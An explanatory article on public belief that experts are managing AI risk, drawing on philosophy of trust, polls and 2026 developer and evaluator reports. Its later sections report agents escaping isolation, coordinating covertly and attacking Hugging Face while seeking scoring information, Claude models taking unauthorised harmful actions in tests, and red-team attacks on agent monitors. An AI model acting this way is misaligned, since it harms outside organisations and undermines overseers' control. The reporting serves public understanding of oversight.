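# Public Belief That Experts Are Handling AI Risk, and What Shapes It

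## What does it mean to believe that experts are handling a risk?

Public belief that experts are handling AI risk is the expectation, among people outside the field, that competent people or institutions are keeping the dangers of AI in check. Writers on AI risk often say that the public wrongly believes this. It is less clear whether people do believe it, since opinion polls in 2026 found majorities who distrust both AI companies and government. The answer largely depends on how the belief is defined, because a person can think that somebody is in charge of a danger and still doubt that they are competent.

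AI risk here covers misuse, accidents and loss of human control. It comes mainly from general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. In misuse, a person uses AI for a harmful end, such as fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. In an accident, the system fails at something its users wanted, for instance by inventing facts or writing flawed code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report also covers wider social effects such as job losses, which raise rather different questions about who is responsible for responding.

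The term "risk managers" covers the several groups that might be keeping these dangers in check. Developers build the models and test them before release. Outside evaluators run their own tests, government institutes do research and advise ministers, and regulators write and enforce rules.

### Four parts of the belief

The full belief that experts are handling a risk combines four assumptions. Airline passengers, few of whom could inspect an engine, usually make all four without thinking. They assume that someone is responsible for the flight's safety, such as the crew, the mechanics, the air traffic controllers or a regulator. They assume that these people know enough, because pilots train for engine failure and engineers have studied why metal cracks. They assume that these people mean well, or at least have their own reasons to avoid a crash. And they assume that these people can act,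 since a captain can refuse to take off and a regulator can ground a fleet. Passengers need all four assumptions to be true, because a skilled mechanic is little protection if her manager can overrule her, and a powerful regulator is not much better if nobody on its staff understands the flight software.

The same four questions have less settled answers for AI. In many cases, developers have given themselves responsibility for managing risk, because most measures are voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into legal duties. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document in which a company describes how it plans to manage risk as its models grow more capable. It is also unclear whether the risk managers know enough, since the inner workings of the models remain poorly understood and tests before release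 do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

A developer may mean well, since it has reasons to want a safe product, but it also has commercial reasons to withhold information and move fast. Its power to act depends on the kind of model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an "open-weight" model, whose files anyone can download and run.

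The whole belief is more demanding than any of its parts, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that someone gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance of being true of AI. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that learning that one of them holds gives no information about the others. The chance that all four hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. This person thinks each part probably true and the whole probably false, and is perfectly consistent in doing so. To be 80% sure of the whole, they would have to be about 95% sure of each part.

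Real conditions are not independent. The chance that they all hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. A state that makes an agency responsible for air safety will usually also pay for experts and grant legal powers, so each condition makes the next more likely. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all four hold is about 58%. One condition can also make another less likely. Many of the people who know most about a leading AI model work for the company that sells it, so deep knowledge and a disinterested motive may seldom occur together. If we know only that each of the four conditions has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20%, if each fails in a separate fifth of cases, to 80%, if they always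 hold or fail together.

### Epistemic dependence

Like passengers on a flight, most people who read about AI cannot check most of what they assume. Having to accept what others say for this reason is called epistemic dependence. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, begins with a list of things he believed without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. The nuclear example shows that an alarmed layperson depends on experts as much as a calm one does.

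Hardwig considers an expert A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson B, who has none. B has good reasons to think that A has evidence, such as the years A has spent on the subject. These are reasons to believe in A, and they add nothing to the case for p itself. B may also lack the training to repeat A's work, or the talent ever to acquire that training, and may be unable to follow A's evidence or see why it is good.

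Hardwig held that B can nonetheless be rational in believing p. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he thought absurd. He also argued that people can think for themselves on a few subjects, but that anyone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude and untested opinions, because nobody has the time or ability to do all the necessary inquiry. Asking other experts whether A is any good doesn't make B independent, because B then relies on those experts too.

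Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. None could have vouched for the whole paper from personal knowledge, and presumably no one person could vouch for the safety of an aircraft or a large AI system that way either.

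A layperson may still reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, because a fellow expert can test the argument and ignore the character of the person making it. When experts are divided and a layperson cannot tell which of them are best, he thought the layperson could only suspend belief or pick a side on admittedly non-rational grounds.

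Hardwig's argument makes it rational to believe that experts have AI risk in hand only under some conditions. He insisted that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a voter relies on a minister, the minister relies on a company, and the company has not established that its model is safe, then nobody in the chain has grounds for the belief. He also distinguished having good reasons to think that an expert knows something from merely believing that the expert does. A person who has never heard an expert call AI safe, but supposes that somebody must be dealing with it, merely believes. The argument also concerns only what experts know, and an expert may know exactly how dangerous something is without having the authority to stop it.

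An airline passenger can also see, without any expertise, that planes almost always land safely. There is no comparable record for AI dangers that have not yet happened.

### Trust, confidence and tacit reliance

People use "trust" for several attitudes, but researchers who study risk distinguish trust from confidence. Trust, in their narrower sense, is a willingness to rely on someone because of their perceived values and intentions. Confidence is the expectation, based on past performance or established procedure, that things are under control. Trust is mainly about whether risk managers mean well, while confidence is about whether they know enough and can act, since a good record is some evidence of both knowledge and ability. For example, a passenger may think an airline is greedy and still be confident that its planes will arrive. The distinction follows a model that the psychologists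 Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher published in 2003, which Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested experimentally in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*.

Trust and confidence are defined separately, but in the model trust influences confidence, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority. If so, someone who likes a regulator's values will also tend to expect it to perform better, which is another reason the four parts of the belief are not independent.

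Tacit reliance is acting as if someone competent were managing a risk, whatever one says when asked. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill noted that Britons told pollsters they distrusted companies, police and hospital consultants, yet still drank tap water, called the police and complained when their operations were late. O'Neill took such behaviour as evidence of trust only where people had an alternative, such as buying bottled water if they suspected the tap water. Nobody can opt out of a public harm, so O'Neill considered carrying on as usual in the face of one to be poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Much AI risk is of this kind, because a person who never uses a chatbot is still exposed to a cyberattack that AI made easier.

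People can say they trust experts while having little belief in them. *Risk and Trust* (Szerszynski, 1999) discusses research by the sociologist Brian Wynne and colleagues in West Cumbria, a part of England where many people lived alongside the nuclear industry. One focus group participant there said "we have to believe them". Wynne called this "as-if" trust, a way of living with a dependence one cannot escape, and found that it went along with private mistrust. Szerszynski suggested that telling the operators of a dangerous plant that one trusts them can also be an attempt to hold them to their duty.

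A single poll question can therefore measure only part of the belief that experts are handling a risk. A question about trust in AI companies specifies who manages the risk, so it cannot show whether respondents think someone else, such as a regulator, is handling it. It may also leave unclear whether the answer concerns motives or ability. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a systematic review, found that many studies combine the two or fail to distinguish them. *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of work on trust and risk communication, includes a common research definition of trust as the expectation of competence, honesty and benevolence, which omits the power to act. O'Neill similarly complained that respondents average away their real judgements because polls allow only one answer. For example, someone might trust a family doctor with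 a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

Asking about each part separately would help, but the same people would have to answer every question. If four polls each found that 80% of the public agreed with a different part, the share who agreed with all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

### Where the claim about AI comes from

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), a blog post of 29 March 2023, is a clear early statement of the claim. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and alignment is the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that anyone watching from a distance could easily suppose that plenty of people were working on alignment because so many were talking about it, and that he had once thought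 so himself.

To argue the contrary, he first pointed to how few people worked on alignment. He roughly estimated that in early 2023 there were about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, and that OpenAI's relevant team had about seven people out of a staff of some 400. He then went through the main lines of research and judged that hardly any addressed the central difficulty, that people would be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves. There was, he wrote, "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day". In terms of the four parts, his complaint was that too few people had taken on the job and that they did not know enough. He did not accuse OpenAI of bad motives, and thought it would gladly have hired more alignment researchers. He also considered the problem solvable.

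Aschenbrenner was addressing readers who already followed arguments about AI online, and he wanted to challenge the complacency of people he had met. The claim about the wider public appears in a reader's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post. The reader doubted that alignment was solvable, and worried that work on it gave ordinary citizens, politicians and journalists the impression that very clever people were making AI safe and would probably succeed. Neither writer offered a survey or other evidence of what the public believed.

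Aschenbrenner returned to the theme in June 2024 in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of Situational Awareness, his long essay on the future of AI. He wrote that there was "no crack team coming to handle this" and traced the belief that there was one to childhood, when people imagine that heroic scientists and calm leaders will step in once things get serious. This explanation is a conjecture that drew on his own experience. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), and a critic writing in Lawfare argued that his claims needed closer scrutiny because of this financial interest. Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the outcome applies to those who raise an alarm as well as to those who reassure.

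## How far do AI experts say the risk is under control?

Whether the public would be wrong to believe that experts are handling AI risk depends on how well they are handling it, which nobody can measure directly. The best available evidence is what developers, researchers and outside evaluators say, and how well their statements hold up when checked. Much of the detailed public evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because it published long risk reports and let outsiders review them. Other companies may be handling the risk better or worse.

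### What developers admit about their models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He thought these people were right to be concerned, and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

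Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so they can usually explain why it did something. Developers of a generative AI model choose its general design, data and training method, but training then sets billions of numbers that no one chose individually. Amodei compared this to growing a plant, where the gardener provides the light and the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another.

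For this reason, developers struggle to rule out unintended harmful behaviour. They can test a model by watching its behaviour, but a deceptive model might behave well while watched. Amodei likened this method to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also have no way to find every "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, except by trying them out. The same opacity makes the danger hard to prove. Amodei wrote that no one had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real use, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable.

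Amodei was fairly hopeful about interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, though they thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei bet that such tools would reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be at least three years before the tools were ready. Anthropic's own target of detecting most model problems by 2027 was more ambitious than his bet.

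Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk of catastrophe from its current models as low. In a February 2026 report on sabotage, it considered whether models that write code for powerful organisations might abuse their access, for instance by inserting security flaws, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible". In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective.

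The August rating depends on several probability judgements. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating for this risk therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on anyone's ability to contain it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance of containing it would leave at most a 0.8% chance of catastrophe by this route. If the chance of misalignment were 20%, that maximum would be 8%.

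Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong about this. Models might hide more ability, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as they grow. The company also disclosed some lapses, including an unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's walk-through of the document, adds an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

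Outside reviewers have accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions and criticised some of its reasoning. The most active is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the sabotage report and found its evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

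### What AI researchers think

Most AI researchers do not work at the leading companies, and surveys of them give rather different impressions depending on the question. A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

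In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for such numbers. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and gives those who think about AI's risks in other terms no way to express their views. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future.

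Their own survey, from June and July 2024, invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and 4% alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In a separate question, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

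These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues measured which worry came first, so some of the other 97% may also think extinction possible, and the survey does not show that they think the danger is under control. However, a probability of 10% may be little more than a guess by someone who has rarely considered the subject. Both surveys also depend on who chose to reply. The response rate in 2024 was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, at some distance from the most advanced models.

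O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they think this applies to AI. If so, an outsider who hears mainly from investors and commentators will get an exaggerated impression of how much anyone knows.

Field tried to find out why experts disagree so widely. Some, such as Yann LeCun, put the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their views fell into two groups. One group regards AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other thinks advanced AI will act as an agent with its own drives, such as self-preservation. The table gives the overall share who agreed with each of five statements, and each group's average on a scale from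 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement put by Field | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
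| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement about turning AI off comes closest to measuring whether respondents think people can keep control of AI, and only about a third agreed with it. Many also held two compatible views, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that they still deserve researchers' concern.

Field found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He concluded that explaining such concepts more clearly might change minds. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about ten of the respondents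 were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship Field was affiliated with.

All of these surveys predate 2025, and some answers may be out of date. In Field's sample, for example, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Who can check the companies, and who can stop them

Two thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. In practice, the companies do most of the checking themselves and decide how much outsiders may see. In 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards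 Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR called this access unprecedented. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Other reviews are much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

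Evaluators have also run test attacks on the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026. Later that year, one employee each from METR and the safety group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. These exercises are good evidence that somebody is looking for weaknesses, but an evaluator that finds one can only report it and cannot make a company delay a model.

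Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

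It is unclear how much control this gives the Commission. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law does not cover testing before release, because it exempts research, yet the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The Commission also needs people who can judge what it inspects. METR provides technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office and also works with the companies, so the regulator and the public may end up relying on the same few specialists.

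Experts also disagree about whether anyone could halt AI development. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the technology's progress was unstoppable: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks that governments could stop the companies and that the companies could choose to stop. By September 2026, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

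### Motives and openness

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic testing the company's openness as well as its progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the development of AI, which matters for control because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. When METR included models from all developers in one of its main calculations, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

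Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company that cared only about its competitors would want the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

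METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it used this right. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of appeals to authority at least ends with someone who has seen the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but admitted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The result would have been useful evidence of the company's priorities.

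The assessment also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a gain above 2 seemed plausible. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out most of the doubt.

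A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy makes it a threshold. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

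OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", saying that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement.

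Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the investigation's findings. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about who may pass on what. But evaluators learn a good deal from conversations with staff, and will learn less if staff think they could be fired for a misjudged conversation.

### When the systems got out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly seeking information about how the evaluation was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack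 on an outside company, and the barriers meant to prevent one had failed.

Anthropic had similar failures. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet, while telling the models that they were in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had another incident with Claude Mythos 5 in tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and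 the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

One can reasonably argue that these events show a field managing its risks. They happened in tests designed to draw out dangerous abilities, with the safeguards in Anthropic's publicly released models switched off. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident. Anthropic told everyone affected by its four cases, published accounts of them and changed its practices within weeks. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

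Other evidence also supports the view that the risk is under control. Anthropic raised its own risk rating when it could have left it unchanged. METR, which had seen the private evidence and had criticised the company before, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders attack their monitoring systems, which could have exposed embarrassing problems. A public authority can now impose large fines. Aviation became safe partly because people investigated failures and corrected their causes, so disclosing failures may be a sign of competence, and a company that disclosed none would not obviously be safer.

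One reason to doubt that the risk is under control is that some failures took months to find or fix. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, when the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR. The chemical and biological filter had a gap for eleven months. Isolation is among the simplest safeguards because it does not require anyone to understand how a model works, yet it failed at OpenAI and in tests of Anthropic's models within the same year. The low risk ratings also apply to existing models, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year.

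People can learn from accidents if the accidents stay small enough to recover from. Investigating a plane crash makes later flights safer because each crash affects only a small share of aircraft and passengers. The same method would work for AI as long as its accidents resemble those of 2026, in which people noticed, shut the agents down and repaired the damage. It would help far less with a loss of control that nobody could reverse, and no developer has shown that its methods would prevent one in models much more capable than today's.

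## Do people say they trust those who manage AI?

Most Americans tell pollsters they have little trust in their government or in AI companies to manage AI. They think better of independent experts, and people in several other countries have far more confidence in their governments. Pollsters have mostly asked whether people trust particular institutions to behave well, and have hardly ever asked whether people think anyone knows how to control AI. The American answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that the public believes competent people are managing the danger.

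### Government and the two parties

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked Americans the same two questions in 2024 and 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the later results, from 5,119 adults who answered between 17 and 23 February. Of these, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

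These totals barely changed, but Democrats replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share with little or no confidence. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
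| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so the simplest explanation is that many people were judging the party in power. If the parties were of equal size, a 20-point rise among Democrats and a 9-point fall among Republicans would raise the total by 5.5 points, close to the 5 that Pew found. An older survey fits this explanation. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,700 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in February and March 2020, during Trump's first term. They found that 68% of Republicans, but only 27% of Democrats, at least somewhat trusted the White House to keep society's best interest in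 mind as AI developed.

Democrats who want AI regulated may have lost confidence because Trump's administration has been less willing than Biden's to regulate it, rather than out of party loyalty. Loyalty also cannot explain why 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in a government run by their own party.

Other polls have found similar doubt. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), two thirds expected that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided.

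Few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to a poll that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October 2026 (reported in Fortune: *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that "there is no handling of the issue" beyond letting companies do as they like. Her complaint was that nobody in government had taken on the job, rather than that officials were doing it badly.

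### AI companies and their leaders

Americans have even less trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. The 74% figure is 15 points higher than the share who lacked confidence in companies in Pew's February survey, but this doesn't mean that trust fell by that much in seven months. Quinnipiac asked about leaders rather than companies, and a person may dislike a few famous executives but think their engineers are careful.

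Gallup and Bentley University ask about a much wider group, businesses in general, so respondents might be thinking of a bank that uses a chatbot. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The fall was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, although their share fell from 41% to 35%.

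The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. In the survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%).

Anthropic is one of these companies, so it is unlikely to have designed the survey to produce this result. But the result could help Anthropic, because it was also proposing mandatory independent safety testing, and low trust in companies strengthens the case for that. The large sample reduces the margin of sampling error to 0.6 points, but it doesn't correct for bias from how questions were worded or who joins online panels. Anthropic's totals also include people who skipped a question or answered "don't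 know", so not all of the other 85% expressed distrust.

Most people seem to doubt AI companies' motives without thinking them entirely selfish. CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, or to make everyday tasks simpler. These majorities overlap, so many respondents must have credited the companies with both good and bad motives.

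### Which experts people prefer

People trust independent experts more than companies or government in every survey that compares them, but the size of the gap varies widely. Anthropic found that 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, nearly three times as many as trusted AI companies. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews between 28 August and 4 September 2025, found a much smaller gap. The table shows these results alongside those of Calice and colleagues.

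| Survey | Trust each body to... | Experts | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calice and colleagues, Feb–Mar 2020 | keep society's best interest in mind during AI's development | 23% (university scientists) | 14% (Google) | 14% (regulatory agencies) |
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails | 56% (independent specialists) | 50% (AI developers) | 42% (federal agencies) |
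| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% (independent experts) | 15% (AI companies) | 20% (federal government) |

Trust in AI companies is unlikely to have fallen from 50% to 15% in three months. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a person might trust a company to install some guardrails without wanting it to decide what happens to AI. Fathom's respondents may also have been more favorable to AI, since slightly more of them felt excited about it than concerned.

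How pollsters group the answers matters just as much. Calice and colleagues offered five answers and counted only the top two, "mostly trust" and "trust very much". Adding those who chose "somewhat trust" raises the share who trusted university scientists from 23% to 62%, and the share who trusted Google from 14% to 45%. Fathom counts people who have "some" trust. One could therefore accurately report either that most Americans trusted university scientists on AI in 2020 or that fewer than a quarter did.

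Fathom's figures also show that independent experts had only a small lead over technology companies in strong trust. Some 22% of respondents trusted the experts "a lot", against 20% for the companies. The difference in distrust was larger, with 11% not trusting the experts at all and 20% not trusting the companies at all, perhaps because few people could have named an independent expert. Fathom described the experts in appealing terms, as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", and did not ask about an actual body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. Fathom also uses its report to promote independent verification of AI systems, so it has an interest in finding that people trust independent experts.

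Small changes in wording affect the figures for government too. Fathom found that 42% trusted federal agencies but only 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. Its August 2025 focus groups with voters in Ohio and California help explain why people doubt both government and companies. Participants mostly thought government was slow and uninformed about AI. One California Democrat said that "our legislators aren't AI experts". An Ohio independent said of the companies that "money is a huge driving force". These participants doubted the government's competence and the companies' motives, which are separate parts of the belief that someone is handling AI risk.

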